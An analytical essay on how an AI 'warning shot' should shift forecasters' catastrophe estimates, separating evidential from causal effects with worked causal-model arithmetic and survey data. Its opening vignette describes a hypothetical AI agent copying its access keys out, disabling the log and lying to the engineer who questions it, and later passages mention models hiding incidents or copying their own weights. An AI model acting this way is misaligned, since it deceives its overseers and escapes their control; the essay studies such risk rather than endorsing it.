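# Separating the evidential and the causal effects of an AI warning shot on catastrophe estimates

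## What a warning shot is, and why it moves a risk estimate in two directions

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an AI incident or discovery that falls short of catastrophe but that people could take as a sign of worse to come. Many of the people who worry about such events also estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something on a similar scale, by a given date. There are good reasons to raise that estimate after a warning shot and good reasons to lower it, and the usual way of asking how the estimate should change conflates them.

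Suppose a logistics company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) to look after its servers. One night the agent copies its access keys to a machine outside the company and switches off the log that would have recorded the copying. An engineer notices nine days later because of an odd bill. When she questions the agent, it gives her a false account of what it did. Nobody is hurt. The company publishes its records, and newspapers cover the story for a couple of weeks.

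Two forecasters, Ruth and Anders, had each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% before the warning shot. Ruth raises her estimate to 15% because she had thought that developers had mostly trained this kind of concealment out of their systems, and evidently they haven't. Anders lowers his to 7%. He never believed that the training worked, so the records don't surprise him, but he sees two governments drafting inspection rules that they would have refused to discuss a month earlier.

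The two estimates conflict, but the reasons behind them are compatible. The danger may have been greater all along than Ruth supposed, and the inspection rules may make it smaller than it would otherwise have become. Each forecaster has considered only one effect of the incident. Someone who accepted both reasons would have to weigh them against each other, and could end up above, below, or at her original 10%.

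Ruth and Anders each revise a catastrophe estimate, which is a forecaster's probability that AI causes an existential or similarly extreme catastrophe by a stated date. Ruth changed hers because she changed her mind about alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Alignment difficulty is surely a matter of degree, but worked examples are easier to follow if we treat alignment as either "hard" or "easy". Anders changed his because of the response, meaning what laboratories, governments and the public do because of the warning shot.

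Ruth's reason is the evidential effect of the incident, which is the change in the estimate due to what we learn from the incident about alignment difficulty, holding the response fixed. Anders's reason is the causal effect, which is the change in the risk that the incident causes, holding alignment difficulty fixed. Most of the causal effect comes from the response, but an incident might also, for example, show a method to someone who wants to copy it.

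### Updating by counting worlds

To see how an incident can be evidence, we can imagine 100 possible worlds that each fit everything Ruth knew before the story broke. Alignment is hard in 40 of them and easy in 60, so her probability that alignment is hard was 40% before the news. An incident like the one at the logistics company happens in 30 of the hard worlds and 15 of the easy ones.

Now she reads about the incident in the newspaper, which rules out every world without one. Alignment is hard in 30 of the remaining 45 worlds, so her probability that it is hard rises to two thirds. A conditional probability is the share of worlds with some feature, counted only among the worlds where something else is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided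 by the probability of B. Here that is 0.30 divided by 0.45.

Revising a belief in this way is called Bayesian updating, and it is quicker to do with odds. The incident happens in 75% of hard worlds and 25% of easy ones, so it is three times as likely if alignment is hard. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Ruth's initial odds of hard against easy were 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Multiplying the first figure by three gives odds of 6 to 3, which is again a probability of two thirds.

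Only the ratio matters in this calculation, not how frightening the incident is. If incidents of this kind happened in half the hard worlds and half the easy ones, the ratio would be one, and Ruth should still say 40% after reading the story, however much it upset her. Anders is more or less in that position, because he expected concealment whichever way the larger question came out. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call to halt the development of more capable general AI, includes a related condition. The essay says that an event can change minds only if, among other things, the audience has not fully predicted it.

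The absence of a warning shot is also evidence. In the example, 55 worlds have no incident, and alignment is hard in only 10 of them, so a forecaster who sees no incident should lower her estimate from 40% to about 18%. To be consistent, anyone who would raise her estimate after a warning shot must also lower it, at least a little, when years pass without one.

The ratio could even fall below one. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writing on AI safety, especially by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, commonly assumed that things would go from seemingly fine to lost without any useful warning. One version of that worry is that the most dangerous systems would be good at hiding. If so, clumsy, visible misbehaviour might be more common in worlds where alignment is easier, and catching an agent misbehaving would be mildly good news. The paper argues that the no-warning assumption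 has weakened. Developers now retrain and replace models often, and a model can be very capable at one task and poor at the next, so half-competent failures look more likely than they once did. Most forecasters would probably agree with Ruth that an incident is bad news about alignment, but that is a judgement about AI systems and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

Once Ruth thinks it more likely that she lives in a hard world, her catastrophe estimate also rises, because catastrophe is more common in hard worlds. This reasoning doesn't require the incident to have caused any of the danger.

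### Reading the barometer and pushing the needle

The barometer is the standard illustration of that last point. When air pressure drops, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm follows soon after. Someone watching the barometer can predict the storm, but the falling mercury doesn't cause it. The drop in pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a confounding factor, or confounder, which is a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other.

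If somebody instead pushes a barometer's needle down, the reading is low but the air is unchanged, so the reading is no longer evidence about whether it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a value we merely observe arose in the normal way, so it carries information about its causes and their other effects. When we intervene, we override the normal causes and lose that information.

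A numerical example in the same entry shows how large the gap can be. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she can't detect. It tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine, but bananas have no effect on her migraines. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days, each of the two effects has a 90% chance of occurring, and on other days a 10% chance. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. But if something other than the deficiency determines whether she eats one, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way.

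A warning shot differs from the bananas and barometers in these examples because it can affect the outcome. A closer comparison is a barometer in a fishing harbour, where the outcome is drownings. Low pressure brings storms, which drown people, but it also lowers the needle, and skippers who see a low needle stay in port. The harbour's records might well show more drownings on low-needle days than on other days, since not every skipper looks and some boats are already out. Even so, the low needle doesn't cause drownings. Pushing it down by hand on a calm morning would keep boats in the harbour and, if it changed the number of drownings at all, reduce it.

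Warning shots have this structure, or at least the argument between Ruth and Anders assumes they do. Alignment difficulty is the confounder, like the air pressure, because it makes both alarming incidents and catastrophe more likely. The warning shot corresponds to the needle, and the response to it corresponds to the skippers' decision to stay in port. Catastrophe can therefore be more common in possible worlds with a warning shot than in those without one, even if a warning shot would reduce the chance of catastrophe in every world.

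"The chance of catastrophe given a warning shot" can mean two things. Observational conditioning gives the probability of catastrophe in worlds where a warning shot is observed, written P(C|W). Interventional conditioning gives the probability of catastrophe if somebody made a warning shot happen regardless of alignment difficulty, written P(C|do(W)) in notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A forecaster who has just seen an incident needs the observational number, because the incident arose in the ordinary way and is a clue to how hard alignment is. Someone deciding whether to publicise an incident or stage a demonstration needs the interventional number, because that decision can change what people do but not how hard alignment was to begin with.

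"Regardless of alignment difficulty" is a hard condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial by hand, but checks the air pressure first and matches the dial to it. The dial still predicts storms, even though a person now freely chooses its setting. The correlation vanishes only if the setting is independent of the pressure, as when a randomising device picks it. Similarly, if a laboratory stages a frightening demonstration because its researchers have privately grown worried about their models, the demonstration looks like an intervention, but outsiders can still learn from it that the researchers are worried.

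### Defining the event without its consequences

Some existing definitions of "warning shot" assume that the event reduces risk, but this analysis needs one that leaves that question open. The *Warning shot* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site much used by people who work on catastrophic risks, was last edited in September 2023. It describes a global catastrophe that "indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin.) An earlier version of the page also described the catastrophe as increasing awareness and concern, and thus making an existential catastrophe less probable.

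Under that definition, the causal effect of a warning shot is always to lower the risk, because an accident that frightened everybody but changed nothing, or that made matters worse, would not count as one. The definition also can't be applied on the day of the incident, because nobody would know until long afterwards whether the risk had gone down. A historian who used it to look for past examples would collect only the cases where the risk fell.

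Other definitions depend less heavily on the reaction. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* asks for an event that AI causes and that "inspires greatly increased concern". The concern doesn't have to do any good, but an event without it doesn't count. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls the usual notion "a viciously circular definition", because people promise to take a risk seriously once something happens that makes them take it seriously. His example is the threatening behaviour in 2023 of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which some people saw as a warning and others as a funny bug that the company could patch. He concludes that there will be no warning shots, because people have to judge whether an event is one and can never simply observe it.

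He is right about the label as people commonly use it, but we can instead define a warning shot by what happened. It is an AI incident or discovery, short of the catastrophe being estimated, that people *could* take as a sign of worse to come. Whether they do is part of the response, not the event. *Preparing for a warning shot* comes close to this definition with "a non-existential public display of misalignment", and says the default reaction might be good or bad. A reader later applied the phrase to the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defining a warning shot by the event lets readers do this right away, without waiting to see how governments interpret it.

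The phrase "could take as a sign" makes the definition loose. It covers a great deal, including Sydney, and anyone who writes a forecasting question will have to say which deaths, damage or behaviour count. That still seems better than a definition that assumes the conclusion.

Separating the event from the reaction also lets us include cases that a definition by effect would exclude. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it judges that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators establish the cause, most of the public has moved on. Elmore argues that people who don't already have a picture of the danger will not experience such a disaster as a warning. In the vocabulary used here, the event is a severe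 warning shot with almost no response. An attentive forecaster would learn a great deal about alignment from it, but it would do very little to make anybody safer.

In real cases, too, the strength of the public reaction may not match how much an event reveals. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks, neither of which involved AI agents. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. This was the more technically sophisticated attack, but hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to panic buying and drew a White House response. The essay also suggests that a serious AI-assisted attack might chiefly persuade people to buy more AI for defence.

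The response could also be strong and harmful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models competitors racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, a warning shot alone leaves the race much as it was, and under some beliefs the competitors might hold about themselves and their rivals, it speeds the race up. It slows the race only when it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Real governments may behave better or worse than the model implies, but its results are enough to show that Anders was relying on an assumption when he lowered his estimate from 10% to 7%.

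Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) holds that warning shots "should get us very worried" because they are tangible evidence, and that it would be better to have them early, while research and policy have time to respond to them. But he doubts that the attention they attract will be enough to find solutions if the problems are difficult. If he is right, the response to a warning shot helps least in the worlds where alignment is hard, which the incident has just made more probable.

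## Splitting the conditional probability: a causal model with numbers

To weigh Ruth's reason against Anders's, we need a model that includes both. We can draw it as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Alignment difficulty (D) is the confounder, so it has arrows to both the warning shot (W) and catastrophe (C). There are also arrows from W to the response (R) and from R to C.

The diagram leaves out two arrows that could reasonably be included. It has no direct arrow from W to C, which assumes that the incident itself does no lasting harm and matters only through the reaction to it. It also has no arrow from D to R, so alignment difficulty influences what governments and laboratories do only through the incidents they see. Both assumptions make the arithmetic easier, and both could be wrong.

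*AMTAIR*, a project that uses language models to turn written arguments into causal networks, produced a much larger diagram of this kind for Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. It has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and filling it in meant answering more than 100 questions about probabilities. The model here needs nine numbers, few enough to follow by hand.

### Seeing a warning shot and causing one

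Two routes connect W to C in the diagram. One carries the causal effect forward along the arrows, from the warning shot to the response and then to catastrophe. The other goes backwards along the arrow from D to W and then forward from D to C. Like the link between a barometer and a storm, this second route carries evidence but no causal influence.

A forecaster who has seen a warning shot uses both routes at once. Her probability of catastrophe is a sum over the possible combinations of difficulty and response:

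P(C|W) = Σ P(D|W) × P(R|W) × P(C|D,R)

The sum has four terms, because alignment is hard or easy and the response is strong or not. Each term multiplies the chance of that difficulty given the warning shot, the chance of that response given the warning shot, and the risk of catastrophe when the two occur together. The interventional probability looks almost the same:

P(C|do(W)) = Σ P(D) × P(R|W) × P(C|D,R)

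The two formulas differ only in their first factor. The observational formula uses the forecaster's belief about alignment difficulty after the incident, while the interventional formula uses her belief before it.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, justify this substitution by treating an intervention as surgery on the diagram. Setting a variable by hand removes every arrow into it, which for W means only the arrow from D. The surgery doesn't change the proportion of worlds where alignment is hard, or how the response and catastrophe depend on their own causes. But without the arrow from D, W carries no information about D, so alignment is as likely to be hard with a warning shot as without one. The resulting rule, which the textbook calls the adjustment formula, is to calculate the risk for each value of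 the confounder, then average these risks in the proportions that held before the intervention.

We can get the same result by writing the probability of a whole history as P(D) × P(W|D) × P(R|W) × P(C|D,R), with one factor for each variable. Intervening on W deletes the factor P(W|D) and leaves the other three unchanged.

The chapter applies the formula to records of 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% of those who took it recovered, against 87% of those who didn't. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. The drug appears to help both sexes, but it looks harmful in the pooled records, where about 78% recovered with it and 83% without it. This is because most of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often with or without the drug. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all 700 patients gives 83% recovery with the drug and 78% without.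 Similarly, a warning shot could lower the risk of catastrophe at each level of alignment difficulty, yet be associated with higher risk overall because warning shots are more likely when alignment is hard.

### The example in full

Suppose that alignment is as likely to be hard as easy. A warning shot happens in 60% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones, so the likelihood ratio is three, as it was for Ruth. A strong response follows a warning shot 50% of the time. Without a warning shot, a strong response still happens 10% of the time, perhaps because a government listens to its scientific advisers. Without a strong response, the risk of catastrophe is 40% in a hard world and 4% in an easy one, and a strong response halves both risks. These numbers are illustrative and should not be read as estimates.

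Among 10,000 possible worlds, the numbers work out as follows.

| Kind of world | Worlds | With a strong response | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, warning shot | 3,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 30% |
| Easy, warning shot | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 3% |
| Hard, no warning shot | 2,000 | 200 | 760 | 38% |
| Easy, no warning shot | 4,000 | 400 | 152 | 3.8% |

In the top row, for example, half of the 3,000 worlds have a strong response and a 20% risk, which gives 300 catastrophes. The other half have a 40% risk, which gives 600.

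A warning shot lowers the risk of catastrophe in both kinds of world, from 38% to 30% in hard worlds and from 3.8% to 3% in easy ones. But catastrophe is more common overall in worlds with a warning shot. It happens in 930 of those 4,000 worlds, so P(C|W) is 23.25%, compared with 912 of the 6,000 worlds without one, or 15.2%. Judging warning shots by how often catastrophe follows them would therefore make them look dangerous.

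We get the interventional figures by causing or preventing a warning shot in all 10,000 worlds. If we cause one, the 5,000 hard worlds have a 30% risk of catastrophe and the 5,000 easy worlds a 3% risk. That makes 1,650 catastrophes, so P(C|do(W)) is 16.5%. If we prevent one, the risks are 38% and 3.8%, which makes 2,090 catastrophes, so P(C|do(¬W)) is 20.9%.

The risk is 8.05 percentage points higher in worlds where a warning shot happens, even though making one happen lowers the risk by 4.4 points. This is because three quarters of the worlds with a warning shot are hard, compared with a third of the worlds without one. The response to the warning shot makes those worlds safer than they would have been, but they were much more dangerous to begin with.

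A forecaster who accepts all nine numbers should put the chance of catastrophe at 18.42% before she knows whether there will be a warning shot, since 1,842 of the 10,000 worlds end in catastrophe. Her estimate rises by 4.83 points if a warning shot occurs and falls by 3.22 points if she learns that none will. The gap of 8.05 points is the difference between those two updated estimates, so it is larger than either revision.

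### More than one way to divide the gap

The obvious way to divide the 8.05 points is to subtract the causal effect of −4.4 points and call the remaining +12.45 points evidential.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives this division a general form. The paper separates an observed difference into a total causal effect and "spurious" variation, which comes from common causes. The spurious part is the sum of two gaps between observing something and bringing it about, which total 12.45 points in this section's model. The risk is 6.75 points higher if we see a warning shot than if we cause one (23.25% against 16.5%). It is 5.7 points lower if we see that there has been none than if we prevent one (15.2% against 20.9%). "Spurious" is an unfortunate word here, because a forecaster has good reason to use this information.

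The figure of −4.4 points is an average over all worlds, half of them hard. A strong response reduces risk far more in hard worlds than in easy ones. The warning shot lowers the risk by 8 points in a hard world and by 0.8 in an easy one. Since warning shots happen mostly in hard worlds, they reduce risk by more than 4.4 points on average where they actually happen.

If the warning shot had never happened in the 4,000 worlds that had one, alignment would be just as hard, but a strong response would have only a 10% chance. The risk would be 38% in the three quarters of those worlds where alignment is hard and 3.8% in the rest, which averages 29.45%. The warning shot therefore reduced the risk in those worlds by 6.2 points, from 29.45% to 23.25%. The evidential effect is now the difference between 29.45% and the 15.2% risk in worlds without a warning shot, or +14.25 points. The same reasoning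 applied to the 6,000 worlds without a warning shot gives a third pair of numbers.

| Worlds over which the causal effect is averaged | Evidential effect | Causal effect | Question that the causal effect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | +12.45 | −4.4 | How much would making a warning shot happen lower the risk, if we don't know whether one would happen anyway? |
| Worlds with a warning shot | +14.25 | −6.2 | How much did the warning shot that happened lower the risk? |
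| Worlds without a warning shot | +11.25 | −3.2 | How much would a warning shot have lowered the risk where there was none? |

Each row adds up to the same 8.05 points, and which row to use depends on the question. A historian who wants to know whether an incident did any good needs −6.2. Someone deciding whether to stage a demonstration, before anyone knows what the coming years will bring, needs −4.4. After a long quiet period the relevant figure is closer to −3.2, because the quiet is a sign that alignment is easier, in which case a response has less risk to remove.

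The evidential effect is ambiguous in the same way, because it holds the response fixed and its size depends on the level at which we fix it. With a strong response, the risk is 15.5% after a warning shot and 8% otherwise, a difference of 7.5 points. Without a strong response, the risk is 31% after a warning shot and 16% otherwise, a difference of 15 points. The evidential effect is 14.25 points if strong responses are as rare as they would be without a warning shot, and 11.25 points if they are as common as they are after one.

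Comparing worlds with the same response is a good way to isolate the evidential effect of a warning shot, but it gives the wrong causal effect. *The Effects of Interventions* illustrates this with a drug that changes patients' blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure at the end of the study gets the drug's effect wrong, because the change in blood pressure is part of what the drug did. In the warning-shot model, the whole causal effect goes through the response, so an analysis that controlled for the response would remove all of the benefit and leave only the association between warning shots and danger.

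### What goes wrong with a single number

The evidential and causal effects can cancel. This happens if a strong response follows 70% of warning shots and cuts the risk by three quarters, with the rest of the example unchanged. In hard worlds the risk is then 19% after a warning shot and 37% without one, and in easy worlds it is a tenth of that. The overall probability of catastrophe is 14.7% given a warning shot and 14.8% given none. A forecaster with these estimates thinks alignment is 75% likely to be hard if there is a warning shot and 33% likely if there isn't, and that causing one would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20.4% to 10.5%. But if she reported only the two conditional probabilities of catastrophe, she would seem to believe that warning shots have nothing to do with it.

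This matters for anyone looking for crux questions, which are near-term forecasting questions whose answers would change a forecaster's long-run estimate. The usual test is how much the estimate differs between the two answers. By that test, the warning shot in this example is useless as a question, even though whether it happens is strong evidence about alignment and has a large effect on what follows.

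Double counting is an easier mistake to make, because the extra adjustment feels careful. Suppose a forecaster correctly calculates that P(C|W) is 23.25%, then decides to adjust for how governments will respond to the warning shot. A strong response has a 50% chance of happening and would halve the risk, so on average it multiplies the risk by 0.75, and she reduces her estimate to 17.4%. This counts the response twice, because the 23.25% already includes it. The risk after a warning shot would be 31% without a strong response, and multiplying that by 0.75 gives 23.25%.

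She would be right to adjust her estimate if she learned something new about the response, for example that governments had acted. The risk would then be 15.5%, half of 31%. Halving 23.25% instead, to get 11.6%, would repeat the same mistake, because the 23.25% already includes an even chance that governments would act.

Some discussions build the response into the event, which makes it hard to know whether a forecaster has counted it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives the "adequate" example of a model caught clearly copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control. Versions of the same incident that looked more benign would not be adequate. If a forecaster takes "convincing" to mean that a strong response follows, her answer in the worked example should be 15.5%, below the 18.42% she started from. If she defines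 "warning shot" by what happened, the same beliefs give 23.25%, above her starting point.

Mixing the two readings causes a different problem. Suppose two experts agree on every number in the example. One takes "the chance of catastrophe given a warning shot" as a question about what she should think if she saw one, and says 23.25%. The other takes it as a question about what a warning shot would do, and says 16.5%. Their average, 19.9%, is not the right answer to either question, and the published results would show them nearly seven points apart when they differ only in how they read the question.

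Also asking the experts about a world without a warning shot doesn't help. The first says 15.2% and the second says 20.9%, for an average of 18.05%. The first expert meant that the risk is eight points higher when a warning shot happens, and the second meant that a warning shot lowers it by more than four. Averaging their answers would make the panel appear to think that a warning shot raises the risk by a little under two points. With a larger panel, the average would depend on how many experts read the question each way.

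### What it could mean to make a warning shot happen

P(C|do(W)) assumes that somebody makes a warning shot happen without changing anything else. *The Effects of Interventions* describes this as a tacit assumption that the intervention has no "side effects". It gives the example that assigning patients a drug might affect their recovery differently from forcing them to take it against their religious objections. The assumption is hard to satisfy for warning shots, and different ways of causing one give different values of P(C|do(W)).

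Staging a demonstration is the most practical way to produce a warning shot deliberately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. The audience would know, or soon find out, that the scenario was staged. People respond to an incident largely because they take it as evidence, and a staged incident is weaker evidence, so the chance of a strong response would probably be below 50%. If it were 20%, the demonstration would lower the risk by only 1.1 points, to 19.8%, instead of by 4.4 points.

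A fluke comes closer to what the formula describes. Suppose a hardware fault scrambles an agent's instructions while a journalist is testing it, and the agent does something alarming for reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is. Observers who can't tell the difference will respond as they would to a real incident, and the risk will fall by the full 4.4 points. They will also wrongly treat the incident as evidence about alignment. If investigators later trace it to the fault, the response may well fade, and opponents of regulation will be able to cite the false alarm to dismiss the next incident.

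Leaking a concealed incident is a different case, because the leak causes people to know about the incident but doesn't cause the incident itself. Suppose an employee discovers that her company has hidden an incident like the one in the example, and that nobody outside will respond unless they hear of it. She already has the evidence, so she thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard. She estimates the risk of catastrophe at 29.45% if she keeps quiet and 23.25% if she publishes. Publishing therefore lowers the risk by 6.2 percentage points, which is the causal effect in worlds where the warning shot occurred. Everyone else should raise their estimates when they read the story, even though the leak made them safer.

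### Other causes, and responses that depend on difficulty

Carlsmith worried that the attention a warning shot attracts might not be enough if the problems are difficult. In the example, a strong response halves the risk everywhere, and ten elevenths of the average benefit of a warning shot comes from the hard worlds. If a strong response instead halves the risk in easy worlds but cuts it by only a tenth in hard ones, from 40% to 36%, making a warning shot happen lowers the risk by 1.2 points, from 21.7% to 20.5%. The conditional probability after a warning shot rises to 29.25%, because a strong response now does little in the hard worlds, where warning shots are common.

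Alignment difficulty might also affect whether a strong response happens. Researchers inside the laboratories may see worrying signs that never become public, and press their governments to act. Replacing P(R|W) with P(R|W,D) in both formulas accounts for this, and averaging over alignment difficulty still separates the two effects.

The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if we average over everything that directly affects whether a warning shot happens and also affects the chance of catastrophe other than through the warning shot. Alignment difficulty is surely not the only such factor. Commercial pressure could lead companies to deploy systems carelessly, which would make both incidents and catastrophe more likely. Vigilant regulators would catch more incidents and would presumably also be better at preventing catastrophe, so a published incident might be a sign of competent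 oversight. Leaving out commercial pressure makes warning shots look less beneficial than they are, and leaving out vigilance makes them look more beneficial.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell acknowledge that in most practical cases some of these direct causes cannot be measured. The backdoor criterion describes when other variables can replace the unmeasured causes. These variables must not be effects of the warning shot, and together they must block every path between the warning shot and catastrophe that starts with an arrow into the warning shot. Nobody has a complete list of such paths for AI incidents. A forecaster can still use the method on her own beliefs, because the diagram then needs only the causes she thinks matter.

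### Incidents and responses that make things worse

The missing arrow from W to C matters when the incident is severe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* includes AI-caused pandemics among the commonly discussed warning shots. A pandemic bad enough to frighten every government might also kill many of the people who would have drafted the rules, or leave states too poor and suspicious of each other to cooperate. In the example, the benefit of the response disappears if the incident's damage makes a later catastrophe about 27% more likely, since that raises the probability from 16.5% to about 20.9%. We should expect a more severe incident to cause both a stronger response and more damage, and it isn't obvious which grows faster.

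The response to a warning shot can also be weak. *Will there be warning shots?* recalls that around 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book about the danger of superhuman AI. Both events have since happened, mostly in contrived laboratory settings, and the page describes the reaction as "more or less, a collective shrug". If a warning shot leaves the probability of a strong response unchanged, the causal effect is zero. The conditional probability is then 29.45%, and the whole gap between that and 15.2% is evidential.

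The worst responses to a warning shot would increase the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this could happen between two competitors who each choose whether to deploy a powerful system first or let the other do so. If AI causes a catastrophe, both lose the same amount no matter who deployed the system, so that loss cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought therefore gives neither a reason to wait.

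The costs stop cancelling when a competitor believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then includes an additional term, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two chances of deploying safely. For a competitor that gives itself an 80% chance and its rival 60%, the premium is a fifth of the cost of catastrophe. If a warning shot convinces it that a catastrophe would be twice as costly, the premium doubles, which gives it a stronger reason to race.

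This result depends on what the competitors learn from the warning shot. The paper assumes they revise their estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, but an incident like the one at the logistics company is mainly evidence about how likely systems are to behave safely. In the paper's equations, if both competitors' chances of deploying safely fall by the same amount, the saviour premium stays the same and the prize for going first is worth less, because the winner is less likely to enjoy it. That would slow them down at least a little. They would speed up if each concluded that the incident showed how careless the other was, a conclusion companies reach easily.

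If half of all strong responses backfired, raising the risk by 50% instead of halving it, they would cancel the benefit of the other half, and making a warning shot happen would leave the risk unchanged at 22%. Observers would still see catastrophe in 31% of worlds with a warning shot and 16% of those without. They couldn't tell from these two figures whether the responses had achieved nothing, or had done a lot of good in some worlds and a lot of harm in others.

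### When dangerous worlds produce fewer incidents

A response can also backfire by leading developers to conceal incidents, which changes what we can learn from later ones. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. Suppose that after one embarrassing incident, developers in hard worlds hide two thirds of their incidents, while developers in easy worlds, who have less to be embarrassed about, hide none. The public would then hear of an incident in 20% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones. The likelihood ratio would be one, so the probability of catastrophe would be 16.5% whether we saw a published incident or caused one.

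The most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding detection. If so, we should reverse the likelihoods in the example, so that a warning shot happens in 20% of hard worlds and 60% of easy ones. After a warning shot, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 25%, and P(C|W) is 9.75%. Without a warning shot, the probability of catastrophe is 26.6%, so a decade without one would raise our estimate.

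The causal effect doesn't change, because the interventional formula doesn't use the likelihoods. Making a warning shot happen still lowers the risk from 20.9% to 16.5%. The evidential effect changes from +12.45 to −12.45 points. Two forecasters who agree completely about what governments would do after an incident could therefore give conditional probabilities of 23.25% and 9.75%, if the first thinks dangerous systems are clumsy and the second thinks they are discreet.

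Both may be right about different incidents. The example treats a warning shot as something that either happens or doesn't, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by level. Its second level covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and its fourth includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At the fifth, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. Isolated incidents might be more common if systems are too clumsy to hide what they do, while fifth-level incidents are presumably much more common if alignment is hard. Each level would need its own likelihood ratio and chance of a strong response. A forecaster who gives one number for "a warning shot" has averaged over all the levels, probably without working out how much weight each one gets.

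## Expert surveys that asked for a single conditional probability

The numbers in the worked example are made up, but the Forecasting Research Institute published two studies in 2024 that collected estimates from forecasters. Forecasters in both studies estimated how likely an AI catastrophe would be if some nearer-term event happened first, and several of those events were warning shots. Neither study collected separate estimates of the evidential and causal effects, but many of the forecasters explained their answers, and the explanations reveal a good deal about what they took into account.

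### One prompt with two readings

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics" read each other's arguments, talked on video calls and proposed crux questions. The researchers found the concerned participants, all domain experts, through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record on short-range questions, and the other two were domain experts.

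The median concerned participant initially estimated a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the median skeptic estimated 0.1%. The researchers defined a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years.

For each proposed crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, in nearly every case by 2030. They then answered the question "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)", meaning that the event happens, "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" The researchers write C for the crux and U, for "ultimate question", for the catastrophe. This report writes W for the crux and C for the catastrophe, so their P(U|C) is P(C|W) here.

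Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could take this prompt in two ways. An all-else-equal forecast isolates the event's own effect on the risk, while an all-things-considered forecast also accounts for what the event would reveal about the world in 2030. These are close to interventional and observational conditioning, respectively. Based on what participants wrote and said, the researchers believe most gave all-things-considered forecasts. They conclude that they can't say much about whether participants thought a given event would be good or bad in itself.

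Their example is a set of AI regulations that might reduce the risk. But if the US government had passed them by 2030, that could be a sign that AI had developed in alarming ways. A forecaster who raised her estimate on hearing the news wouldn't necessarily think the rules were harmful.

The concerned group's answers on regulation went the other way. Their median estimate was 18% if the regulation question resolved yes and 27.8% if it resolved no. The researchers' caution applies here too, so the gap is not necessarily an endorsement of regulation. Some forecasters may have thought the rules would work. Others may have thought that a government able to pass them would probably be competent in other ways, which is the problem of vigilant regulators from the causal model.

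The researchers asked participants only for their estimate if the event happened. They calculated the other estimate from the rule that the overall probability must be the average of the two, weighted by how likely the event is:

P(C|¬W) = [P(C) − P(W) × P(C|W)] / [1 − P(W)]

Riley, the alias of one concerned participant, gave a 30% chance of catastrophe overall, a 55% chance of a particular event, and a 35% chance of catastrophe if that event happened. Worlds where the event happens contribute 19.25 percentage points to the overall 30%. That leaves 10.75 points for the other 45% of worlds, so the risk in those worlds is 23.9%.

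This calculation is right for someone who conditions observationally, but not for someone who read the prompt as a question about the event's causal effect. Suppose a respondent of the second kind holds the beliefs in the worked example. She reports a 40% chance of a warning shot, an overall risk of 18.42%, and a 16.5% risk given a warning shot. The formula then gives a 19.7% risk without one, which matches neither the 15.2% she believes applies in worlds where no warning shot happens nor the 20.9% she believes applies if somebody prevents one.

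A consistency check would not reveal the misreading either, because 16.5% and 23.25% are both coherent with the other two numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues used such a check to drop thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, that were logically incoherent.

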